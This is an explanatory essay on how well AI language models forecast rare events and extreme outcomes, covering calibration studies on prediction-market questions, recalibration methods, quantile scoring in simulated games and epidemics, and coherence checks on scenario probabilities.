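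Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The 2026 systems answered different questions, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute agrees becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems repeat market prices. GPT-4.5 did so when ForecastBench showed it the market's forecasts, and its own forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. When a model copies a 2% forecast from a market, that forecast is evidence about the market's calibration rather than the model's.

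Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest called FutureEval in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points.

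### What a tie can hide

Neither contest's average shows whether events given a 2% chance happen 2% of the time. FutureEval uses a logarithmic score, which compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose that 20 of 99 questions concern events with a true chance of 3%. The professionals forecast 3% for each, the bots forecast 1%, and the two teams' forecasts match on the other 79 questions. Each time such an event fails to happen, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.99/0.97), or about 2 points, on the professionals. There is a 54% chance that none of the 20 events happens, and the bots then win the season by 0.41 points per question. That margin is bigger than the real one in summer 2026, and it would come entirely from understating these 20 risks threefold. If exactly one of the events happens, the bots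 lose 110 points to the professionals on that question and finish the season 0.72 points per question behind.

ForecastBench's Brier scores are even less sensitive to such errors, and a tenfold mistake at 1% barely changes them. But the contest has about 13,000 questions a year. If a system gave a tenth of them probabilities below 5%, and the questions were independent, those 1,300 forecasts would be enough to reveal a twofold error even at 1%. Neither the institute's announcement of parity nor Metaculus's report on its spring 2026 season breaks the results down by probability.

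### What happened to the events that models called unlikely

Researchers usually check calibration by sorting forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide. For each band, they compare the average stated probability with the share of events that happened. The relevant band for unlikely events is 0 to 10%.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives the counts for five models that had no access to search or market prices. The models answered 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, about events in October and November 2025.

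| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 7 (19%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 10 (26%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 26 (36%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 2 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0 |

Claude gave 36 events a probability below 10%. Its forecasts implied that about two would happen, but seven did (19%). If its probabilities had been right and the questions independent, seven or more would have happened only about 0.3% of the time. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 35%. Events that Claude put between 10 and 20% also happened 19% of the time, so the events it put below 10% were no rarer. Qwen did much worse. Its forecasts below 10% contained almost no information, since those events happened about as often as the 40% rate across all 300 events.

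Some models seem to have given a different number from the one the study requested. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer, then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50%. It was almost certainly giving its confidence in its own answer, so Nel's scoring treated a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes". The conclusion that GPT-5.2 was the worst calibrated of the five models is therefore unreliable. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have done the same thing some of the time. The lowest band should be less affected than the study's other results, since a model is unlikely to answer "no" and then give only 4% confidence in that answer. Claude's numbers fit its answers best, with 191 answers of "no" and 177 numbers below 50%.

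Stale information probably explains part of the result. Claude's training data ended in April 2025, and an outsider in April can be the favourite by October. But a forecaster who knows that six months of news are missing should give fewer extreme probabilities, and Claude still gave a probability below 10% on 12% of the questions.

Models look far better calibrated when they are given news and market prices. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models this way on a benchmark called Prophet Arena. Its questions also come from Kalshi, and about three quarters of the events were in sport. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5, compared with 6.9 for the market. OpenAI's o3 was the best calibrated. Yang and colleagues plot its results by probability band and describe it as almost always right when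 it gives a probability below 10% or above 90%.

Some of this success comes from easy questions. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions, about 53 each. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" has one question for every team, and most teams are obvious long shots, especially to a model that is given the betting prices. "Almost always right" is also a loose standard for rare events. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance of yes to four fifths of all questions, and the answer turns out to be yes for 2% of that group. Yes is then twice as common as the model predicted, but the model is still right about those questions 98% of the time. The error adds only 0.8 percentage points to its average gap between predicted and observed rates.

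Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested plain models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, the overall rate of "yes", would have scored about 0.216. For Claude Opus, the paper reports a calibration term of 0.012, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and the frequency of the events. Taking the square root gives a typical gap of about 11 percentage points. A gap that large would be much more serious for a forecast of 2% than for one of 50%, but the paper doesn't break down its results by probability band, so readers can't tell where the gaps were.

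There is fairly good evidence that plain models from 2025 rated events as unlikely too often. Models with current news and prices probably avoid the worst of this. None of the three studies separates forecasts of 1% from forecasts of 5%, and the weights of extreme scenarios depend on that distinction.

### Errors that push small probabilities up or down

A forecaster who avoids extreme numbers will overstate the probability of rare events. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times comparison of forecasts made before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting. Superforecasters gave a 100% probability of an interest rate cut, the market's probability was in the low 90s, and an AI system's dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters got the best score, but they had left no probability for any other decision. One meeting isn't enough to tell whether the AI system's probability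 was too low or the superforecasters' was too high.

Rounding can make a forecast too high or too low. Nel's prompt and the one Metaculus uses for its own bots both tell the model to give a number from 0 to 100. If the model replies in whole numbers, it has to round a 0.2% chance to 0 or 1%. Across 100 such events, the expected number of occurrences is 0.2, but forecasts of 1% imply one occurrence and forecasts of 0% imply that none can happen. Asking for odds ("one in how many?") lets the model express chances below 1% in whole numbers, although it may round those as well.

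Being asked about an event can also lead a model to give it a higher probability. On a forecasting website this is reasonable, because people write questions about things that might plausibly happen. In FutureEval's spring season, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes, so a forecaster with little other information can reasonably start from that rate. But when a model writes a scenario itself, the scenario's presence on the list is no evidence that anyone expects it. A model that still raised its estimate would overrate its own scenarios, as Tetlock's experts did when they worked through theirs. Good calibration on market questions may therefore not carry over to scenario sets.

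The opposite error is to treat the unlikely as impossible. Metaculus tells its bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo". This is sound advice for most questions, but it works less well when things are changing fast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. (These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) AI solved one in September. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and misses with a common cause don't average out. The weights on ten scenarios about one fast-moving technology could therefore all be wrong in the same direction.

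People make all of these mistakes. Gamblers at racetracks have long overpaid for long shots, and many people ignore dangers they have never experienced. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) draws on his experience working with an AI forecasting company. He finds that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident, and that human forecasters have the same problems.

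Opposite errors can also cancel within a band. If half of the events that a model puts at 3% really have a 0.5% chance and the other half have a 5.5% chance, about 3% of them will still happen.

### Averaging several forecasts

Most forecasting systems query a model more than once and combine the answers. For rare events, the result depends heavily on the method used. If five runs give an event probabilities of 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 20%, the median is 1% but the mean is 4.9%.

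| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% |
| Average of the log-odds | 1.9% |
| Plain average | 4.9% |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. On this scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is a large step, even though the probability falls by only 0.9 percentage points.

The median is the better choice if the run that gave 20% misread the question, but it loses the only warning if that run found a news report the others missed. Metaculus takes the median when it forms its teams for yes-or-no questions. This protects against blunders, but for extreme scenarios someone should also read the reasoning behind the highest forecast.

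Adding more forecasters helps only up to a point. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best bots almost matched them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined using weights learned from earlier questions, matched or beat the strongest single forecaster. Adding more models did not reliably improve the result.

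Forecasters in a group are most useful when they make different mistakes, but models from one company often make the same ones. Li and colleagues measured how strongly different models' squared errors were correlated across questions. Among the four Claude models, the correlation was 0.75 for events after mid-2025, so when one missed badly, the others usually did too. Averaging a hundred runs of one model removes the random variation between runs but leaves any error the runs share.

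An average of forecasts can also be not extreme enough. Suppose two forecasters both start from a base rate of 10%, find separate pieces of reassuring evidence, and arrive at 3%. Each piece of evidence cuts the odds by a factor of about 3.6, so together they cut them by a factor of about 13, which gives a probability of roughly 0.9% rather than the average of 3%. If both forecasters read the same article, the answer is still 3%. Peng and colleagues cite this pooling of separate evidence as one reason to make averages more extreme, but it is a poor reason when the forecasts are five runs of one model with the same search results.

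### Stretching the odds

Recalibration means correcting a forecaster's numbers by using its past record. A common method multiplies the log-odds by a factor a, chosen to give the best score on questions whose outcomes are known:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds

A factor above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which suits forecasters who are too timid, while a factor below 1 moves them towards 50%. Platt scaling, a widely used version of this method, also adds a constant. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 forecasting system that combines Platt scaling with repeated searching.

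The same factor that gently adjusts a forecast of 40% can change a forecast of 1% beyond recognition.

| Original forecast | With a = 1.5 | With a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 43% |
| 30% | 22% | 36% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.8% |

The 1% forecast has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 raises the odds to the power 1.5, which makes them about 1 to 985, or 0.1%.

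The data used to choose the factor will rarely prevent this. For example, the data might contain 300 past forecasts of 30%, of which 22% came true, and 30 past forecasts of 1%, for which 1% was the correct probability. A factor of 1.5 improves the total logarithmic score on the 300 forecasts by about 4.9 nats in expectation. It also makes the other 30 forecasts ten times too low, but this worsens the score by only about 0.4 nats. Choosing the factor with the best total score will therefore give a value close to 1.5, which corrects the 30% forecasts but makes the 1% forecasts far too low. The 30 rare-event forecasts would probably not reveal the error either, as there is a 74% chance that none of the events happened.

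Another method replaces each forecast with the frequency observed in its probability band, but this errs in the opposite direction by raising very small forecasts too much. With Claude's record on the Kalshi questions, it would change every forecast below 10% to 19%, including a 0.01% forecast of an asteroid striking a city. Testers recalibrating scenario weights should fit the correction only on rare events, and leave the smallest weights unchanged if there are too few such events.

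Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, is more flexible because it takes the question into account. A small language model takes the question and another model's forecast as input and returns a distribution over the event's possible probabilities. The mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width measures the calibrator's uncertainty. The calibrator could therefore learn to adjust a 1% forecast about a company merger differently from a 1% forecast about a war.

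Dai and colleagues train the calibrator on both outcomes and human forecasts, because outcomes alone don't show how wide the distribution over an event's probability should be. For example, one distribution might put the probability at exactly 2%, while another gives a 90% chance that it is 0% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Both average 2%, so a single outcome can't distinguish them. To estimate the width, they use the spread of forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket, which they treat as signs of how uncertain the probability is.

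The calibrator was trained on 7,824 questions and tested on 1,614 later ones, excluding sport, weather and cryptocurrency. It was generally more accurate and better calibrated than the older correction methods and models trained specifically for forecasting. These comparisons average over all forecasts, from low probabilities to high ones. One of the measures, accuracy, counts any forecast below 50% as a "no", so it treats 1% and 40% the same. The human forecasts, from Metaculus, are grouped into 100 bins, and the lowest bin doesn't distinguish 0.1% from 0.9%. The calibrator could improve probabilities of 10 or 20%, but there is much less reason to rely on it below 1%.

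### When the model says "unlikely" instead of 3%

Many scenarios give the likelihood of an event in words instead of numbers, which can't be scored until someone assigns them a probability. People disagree about what that probability should be. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

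Official scales were meant to solve the problem, but they differ from one another, especially at the low end.

| Phrase | UN climate panel (IPCC) | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | Below 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("remote") |

A language model was trained on documents that follow each scale and many more that follow neither. If it calls a deadly fungal epidemic "very unlikely", a reader could take that to mean 15%, 3% or 0.1%. For a risk that might kill ten million people, the highest of those readings implies 150 times as many expected deaths as the lowest.

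Testers can measure how consistently a model uses phrases like "very unlikely" by asking it to describe an event's chance in words in one conversation and as a percentage in another. If "very unlikely" goes with 8% for strikes and 0.5% for epidemics, no single table can convert the model's words to numbers, and scoring the words would test the table as much as the model. Even consistent wording would be too coarse for rare events, because verbal probability scales tend to have only one or two terms for everything below 5%. Testers who want to compare a model's extreme scenarios with what happens should therefore ask for numbers from the start.

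## Do models get the size of extreme outcomes right?

Yes-or-no questions can't show whether a model gets the size of an extreme event right. If the question is whether an epidemic will kill more than a million people, 2 million deaths and 200 million both count as "yes". Researchers test forecasts of size by asking for quantiles instead. If a model's p10 is 50 cases and its p90 is 1,000, it gives a 10% chance to fewer than 50 cases and a 10% chance to more than 1,000.

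In May 2026, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in this kind of test, the models that do best on most other tasks tended to make the worst long-range forecasts when a quantity grew quickly and could then collapse.

The researchers asked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, for five quantiles each (p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90). They ranked the models' capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and measured their accuracy with CRPS, estimated from the five quantiles. The correlations below compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking by accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model in every pair forecast better, and −1 would mean that it forecast worse.

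### Games, epidemics and prices

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests models' forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities and fight each other. A program plays all the civilizations, stops at turn 60 and writes a report on their cities, territory, money and technologies. A model reads the report and forecasts those figures for seven later turns, from 90 to 270. The program then plays on to get the answers, which no model can have read in advance.

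The correlation between model capability and accuracy fell from +0.67 at turn 90 to −0.42 at turn 270. The reversal came from quantities that can shrink. At turn 270 the correlation was −0.46 for treasuries, which lost more than 40% of their peak value in 91% of the game worlds, and +0.22 for the number of technologies, which never falls. Much of the effect depends on the treasuries, since the other three quantities that can shrink together had a correlation of only −0.26, which could be chance (p = 0.18).

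To isolate the cause, the researchers generated artificial epidemics with a standard model that divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. With a transmission rate β, each day brings

new infections = β × S × I / N

Infections grow exponentially while almost everyone is susceptible, then slow as susceptible people run out. In these simulations, an intervention also cut transmission by 30 to 70% between day 70 and day 149. The language models saw 60 days of unlabeled case counts and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

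Simple extrapolation fails badly here. If cases double every ten days, 100 cases a day will double 21 times in 210 days and reach about 210 million a day, but the simulated populations had at most a million people.

For comparison, the researchers made a second group of series that grew in a straight line, dropped suddenly and then resumed the same trend. They also used real data, including US measles counts from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine.

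| What the models forecast | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Game worlds, turn 90 | +0.67 |
| Game worlds, turn 270 | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19, 60 country series | −0.51 |
| Measles, 1,339 state-seasons, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

A permanent drop in the straight-line series also left the correlation positive, at +0.70, so a collapse alone doesn't cause the reversal. The researchers attribute it to faster-than-linear growth followed by a break, but they didn't test such growth without a break. Results for house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas and 12 episodes of hyperinflation were in the same direction as those for COVID-19, but both samples are small. Influenza showed no reversal, even though flu seasons also rise fast and then fall.

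### Why a higher p90 can cost so much

The more capable models detected growth and raised their upper quantiles to allow for more of it. In the game worlds, capability had a correlation of +0.75 with the distance from p75 to p90. The share of outcomes below p10 was unrelated to capability.

The pinball loss for a p90 forecast is 0.1 for each unit the forecast is above the outcome and 0.9 for each unit it is below. If the outcome is 100 cases, a p90 of 1,000 has a loss of 0.1 × 900 = 90, and a p90 of 100,000 has a loss of 0.1 × 99,900 = 9,990. The loss for forecasting too high has no upper limit, even though the rate per unit is low.

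Yet higher upper quantiles were usually better calibrated. If p90 is correct, 90% of outcomes fall below it. On average across the models, only 61% of outcomes fell below p90 in the game worlds at turn 270 (for the four quantities that can shrink), and only 21% did for measles 16 weeks ahead. The more capable models came closer to 90% in both cases but still got worse scores.

The researchers say this happens because ordinary cases are more common than extreme ones, so raising the p90 worsens the score more often than it improves it. That may be true of the game worlds, but it can't fully explain the measles results, where the outcome was above p90 in almost four cases out of five. Since an undershoot is penalized nine times as heavily as an overshoot, the overshoots can only have dominated the scores if some of them were enormous.

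At 16 weeks, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 each had an average error above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for three Mistral models. DeepSeek-V3 is not one of the more capable models in the group. Excluding the Mistral models weakens the measles correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, which is compatible with no relationship (p = 0.34).

Ranking the models limits the influence of one terrible model, but a single terrible forecast can still lower a model's rank. Suppose a model is off by 400 cases in 999 seasons and by 1 million in the last. Its average error is about 1,400, so it ranks below a model that is off by 600 every time. Scoring the logarithm of the case count would prevent this. On a base-10 scale, the penalties for the two forecasts above would be 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 90 and 9,990.

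### The same forecasts under the Brier score

The researchers also turned the game forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. For each quantity and date, they used the median outcome across the worlds as a threshold, calculated the model's probability of exceeding it from the five quantiles, and computed a Brier score. For the quantities that can shrink, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under CRPS, even though both scores were based on the same forecasts.

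For example, suppose forecast A gives a 90% chance of 100 cases and a 10% chance of 1,000, while forecast B gives a 90% chance of 100 cases and a 10% chance of 100,000. Both give a 10% chance of more than 500 cases, so if 100 cases occur, both have a Brier score of 0.01 at that threshold. CRPS adds up that 0.01 over every threshold between the outcome and the forecast's higher value, so A scores 0.01 × 900 = 9 and B scores 0.01 × 99,900 = 999.

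The choice of threshold doesn't explain the reversal. For measles, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from one that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded, and more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Their worse CRPS must therefore come mostly from even higher thresholds, which few outcomes reached.

This limits what the contests in the previous section can show about scenario sets. A model could do well on thousands of yes-or-no questions and still put the top of its range at 100,000 when 1,000 would have been reasonable. A planner who relied on that range to buy hospital beds for the worst case could buy far too many.

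### Model size and post-training

Comparisons across companies mix capability with many other differences, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1. They took two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Each version continued 100 epidemic series and 100 straight-line series ten times, and the spread of the ten continuations served as its forecast. These are the median errors (CRPS) 210 days ahead:

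| Version of Llama 3.1 | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but on none of the straight-line series. At 16 days there was no clear sign of the problem.

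The experiment used an unusual prompt, a bare list of numbers with no instructions and none of the formatting that post-trained models are normally given in a conversation. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the numbers were counts of people or that they couldn't exceed a million. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how these models continue a number series, but weaker evidence about how they would answer a question about an epidemic. Meta's post-training also combines several kinds of training, so the experiment can't show which one caused the harm.

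### Does it help to say what the numbers are?

If unlabelled numbers cause the reversal, naming the subject should remove it. It did for COVID-19, but it only weakened the reversal for house prices, measles and the artificial epidemics. The reversal remained for hyperinflation, and a more explicit hint that the trend might break made the forecasts worse.

COVID-19 is a poor test of the remedy. A model that knows it is looking at COVID-19 counts may simply remember what happened next.

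The hyperinflation result is more troubling because lack of knowledge doesn't explain it. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 countries and periods, 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the inflation crisis. The two misses were both for Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, where the models described the boom before the crash. Some models raised the possibility of a break while working on a forecast, then discarded it. Checking that a model knows about past catastrophes therefore doesn't show that its forecasts allow for new ones.

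### Reasons for caution

The researchers chose house prices, hyperinflation and COVID-19 because the growth trend in each had already broken. That was the only way to test whether the models could cope with a break, but it biases the comparison against forecasts that give continued growth a substantial chance. Suppose forecast B in the example is exactly right, and the chance of 100,000 cases is 10%. Over all possible outcomes, B's average CRPS is about 8,990 and A's is about 9,980, so B is better, since lower scores are better. But in a sample that contains only the cases where growth stopped at 100, A always scores 9 and B always scores 999. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, because the sample leaves out the disasters rather than the quiet years. The measles data are more convincing because the researchers did not select seasons by how severe they became.

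Limited reasoning could also have hurt the stronger models, because the researchers set most models to reason as little as possible in the tests on artificial and historical series. When they let three of the strongest reason at length about measles, the long-range errors hardly changed. Among 11 models that reasoned during the game test, the reversal at turn 270 was stronger than in the full group (−0.56 against −0.42), but the difference means little with so few models.

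### A second test with newer models

In November 2026, the institute published a larger test with the same game. In a second paper titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models, including several more capable than any in the May study. The team played eight games to turn 60 and then replayed each one 1,000 times from that point, so they could compare a forecast with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one.

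This time the more capable models made better forecasts of quantities at every date.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable |
| Outcomes per question | 1 | 1,000 |
| Quantiles | p10 to p90 | p5 to p95 |
| Last date forecast | Turn 270 | Turn 210 |
| Treasuries among the quantities | Yes | No |
| Correlation of capability with accuracy | −0.36 at turn 210 | +0.59 over all dates |

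The November test is not an exact replication and does not show why the sign changed. The absence of treasuries probably matters, since they contributed most to the earlier reversal. Most of the quantities in the new test also grew strongly after turn 60. Raising the upper quantiles improves scores when growth continues and worsens them a lot when growth breaks, so the same tendency could produce both results. If so, whether stronger models are worse at extremes depends on how often growth continues in the cases tested.

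The result also differed when models were given a fuller description of an epidemic. Lee and colleagues told the models that a disease was spreading among 5,000 people, gave its transmission rate and the counts so far, and asked how many more people would be infected by day 40 and day 60. More capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.75, but this test had only four outbreaks and much shorter horizons than the one in May. Only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast from the textbook equations using the same information. When the mechanism behind a quantity is well understood, a user would do better to ask the model to run the relevant equations than to ask it for a number.

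None of the models was good in absolute terms. In the game, a simple rule that added the changes seen in other games to the current value had an error of 0.07 on the paper's scale, against 0.40 for the best model. The rule had an unfair advantage because the models hadn't seen the other games, but the gap shows how much of their error came from not knowing how far the value usually moves in such games.

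The models' most common mistake was to set the upper quantiles too low. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile 25% of the time. They exceeded it 55.8% of the time at turn 210, and 82.3% of the time at 20 weeks in the historical measles data. Part of the measles error may come from the season, since unlabelled counts from a quiet month don't show that cases usually rise towards spring. But the error persisted in a smaller sample where the prompt named the disease.

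Models can also set the low end of their range too high. In the earlier game test, about half of the treasuries ended below the model's p10 at the longest horizons, when only a tenth should have. Economic collapse is a tail event, just as an epidemic is, and a planner who worries only about the top of the range would overlook it.

### Rare events too likely, large values too small

Another result in the November paper seems to contradict these low upper quantiles. Lee and colleagues ran a version of the game SimCity, with no human player, and asked models about disasters and other events in 15 cities. They replayed each situation 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. On 940 questions about events with a true chance of 5% or less, every model's average estimate was too high, ranging from 5% to 30% compared with a true average of 1.5%.

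In a test of eight models, forecasts depended partly on how the researchers asked for them. Forecasts for rare events were 15 percentage points too high on average when each prompt contained one question, and 7 points too high when it contained 50. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the questions asked one at a time, the same number the prompt used to show how to format an answer.

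The researchers also pushed the result upwards by picking questions with low true probabilities. A forecast for a 1% event can be too low by at most one percentage point but too high by up to 99, so almost any confusion makes the average too high. The strategy game result covered only questions with true probabilities between 5 and 95%, and this selection had the opposite effect. Forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, while the events had an average chance of 43.6%. A fair check would group all the questions, including the impossible and near-certain ones, by what the model forecast.

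Even so, a model may give a named disaster too high a probability but, when asked for a range of outcomes, give one that stops well short of the values such a disaster would produce. Raising or lowering every tail probability in a scenario set would make one of these errors worse.

### How often do stated ranges contain the truth?

The simplest way to test a model's ranges is to count how often they contain the answer. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer and let them search for information first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. All three missed more than twice as often as the 10% expected from well-calibrated ranges. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

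The game forecasts were worse. The range from p5 to p95 should contain 90% of the replayed outcomes, but it contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. A range can miss outcomes because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place, and these counts don't distinguish between the two.

Asking a model for a higher confidence level does not reliably make its ranges wide enough. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), models gave ranges for questions that call for an order-of-magnitude estimate. As the stated confidence rose, the share of ranges that contained the answer levelled off well below the stated level. The paper suggests that the models behave as if they had access to only a truncated set of possible answers.

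Suppose a model's forecasts cover only the middle 80% of the true distribution but assign that part all of the probability. The model's 90% range then contains the truth 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time, its 99% range about 79%, and its 100% range only 80%. The top of the 100% range is the true 90th percentile, so one outcome in ten would be higher than the model's maximum. A planner who asks this model for a one-in-a-hundred worst case would get roughly a one-in-ten case.

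The paper's remedy is conformal prediction, which widens ranges according to past mistakes. A tester takes questions with known answers, measures how far each answer fell outside the model's range, and widens new ranges by enough to have included the desired share of those answers. This works on average if the new questions resemble the old ones, but it is fragile for extremes. With 99 past questions, a 99% range must be widened enough to have included every answer, so the single worst miss determines the width. If the past questions included no pandemic, the widened range may not allow for one. The correction also does not show how far beyond the range an outcome could go.

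### What p90 leaves out

Most of the evidence in this section stops at p90 or p95, but scenario sets often include outcomes with a chance of 1% or less. A model can get p90 right and still get the rest of the tail wrong. The three curves below all have a p75 of 100 and a p90 of 250.

| Shape of the distribution | p99 | p99.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 510 | 700 |
| Log-normal | 1,210 | 3,830 |
| Power law with exponent 1 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

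Someone who checks only p75 and p90 can't tell these curves apart, even though their one-in-a-thousand outcomes differ by a factor of up to about 36. Lower quantiles would distinguish these three curves, but no score based only on quantiles up to p90 depends on how a forecast spreads the 10% of its probability above p90.

Testers can ask about the missing part directly, starting with quantities whose tails are already known. For example, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude. A tester could ask a model, in separate conversations, how many earthquakes a year exceed magnitude 6, 7 and 8, and check whether each answer is about a tenth of the one before. The tester could also ask what share of the historical epidemics listed in the first section killed more than 100,000, 1 million and 10 million people. The tester would then calculate a tail exponent from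 each pair of answers and compare it with the exponent from the record, allowing for uncertainty in the record.

Good answers would show that a model can recall that a distribution has a fat tail, perhaps from a paper that printed the exponent. To test whether the model uses that knowledge, the tester should also describe a new case, such as an outbreak in its third week, and ask for the chance of passing each threshold. The hyperinflation results suggest that a model can have relevant knowledge without using it. The models recognized almost every crisis by name, but their ranges still didn't allow for how extreme such crises can become.

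## Do the weights in a scenario set fit together?

A tester may have to wait decades to learn whether 2% was the right probability for a scenario, but can check within minutes whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Probabilities must follow certain rules whatever happens, so if a model's probabilities break a rule, at least one of them is wrong. Forecasters call a set of probabilities coherent if it follows all the rules.

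Each row below is a separate invented example about the worst new epidemic of the next ten years.

| Rule | Answers that break it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that exclude one another and cover every possibility sum to 100% | Over 1 million deaths: 5%. 1 million or fewer: 92% | The sum is 97% |
| A higher threshold can't be more likely than a lower one | Over 1 million deaths: 5%. Over 10 million: 6% | Passing 10 million means passing 1 million too |
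| A longer period can't lower the chance that an event has happened | Over 1 million deaths within five years: 7%. Within ten years: 5% | The ten years include the first five |
| A detailed story can't be more likely than any of its parts | Over 1 million deaths: 5%. Over 1 million deaths from a laboratory leak: 6% | Every case of the second is a case of the first |
| P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | Over 10 million deaths: 2%. A dangerous new virus appears: 10%. Over 10 million deaths if it does: 20%; if it doesn't: 1% | 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9% |

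The rule about longer periods applies only to the chance that something has happened by a given date. The chance that an epidemic is still spreading on a given date, for example, can fall as the date gets later.

The invented set from the first section implies an 8% chance of more than a million deaths. Suppose a tester asks the same model about that outcome alone in a new conversation, and it gives 5%. The tester then splits the outcome into four causes and asks about each in a separate conversation. The model gives 5% for an influenza virus, 4% for a coronavirus, 3% for another virus and 2% for anything else, a total of 14%.

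The model has now given three probabilities for the same event: 5%, 8% and 14%. The tester can calculate a minimum error without knowing the true probability. The value closest to both 5% and 14% in relative terms is 8.4%, which differs from each by a factor of about 1.7, so at least one of those two answers is wrong by that factor or more.

### Betting against the model

Suppose the model will buy or sell, at a price set by its stated probability, a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. A bettor buys a ticket on "over 1 million deaths" from the model for $5 and sells the model one ticket for each of the four causes, for $14 in total. If no epidemic kills over a million people, no ticket pays out and the bettor keeps the $9 difference. If one does, the bettor collects $100 on the general ticket, pays $100 on the ticket for that cause, and still keeps $9.

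A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of possible payout. In the example, the guaranteed profit is $9 on five $100 tickets, or 1.8 cents per dollar.

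Like the Brier score, this measure is barely affected by errors in the tail. If a model puts the probability of an epidemic with over 10 million deaths at 1% in one conversation and 0.1% in another, the guaranteed profit is only 0.45 cents per dollar.

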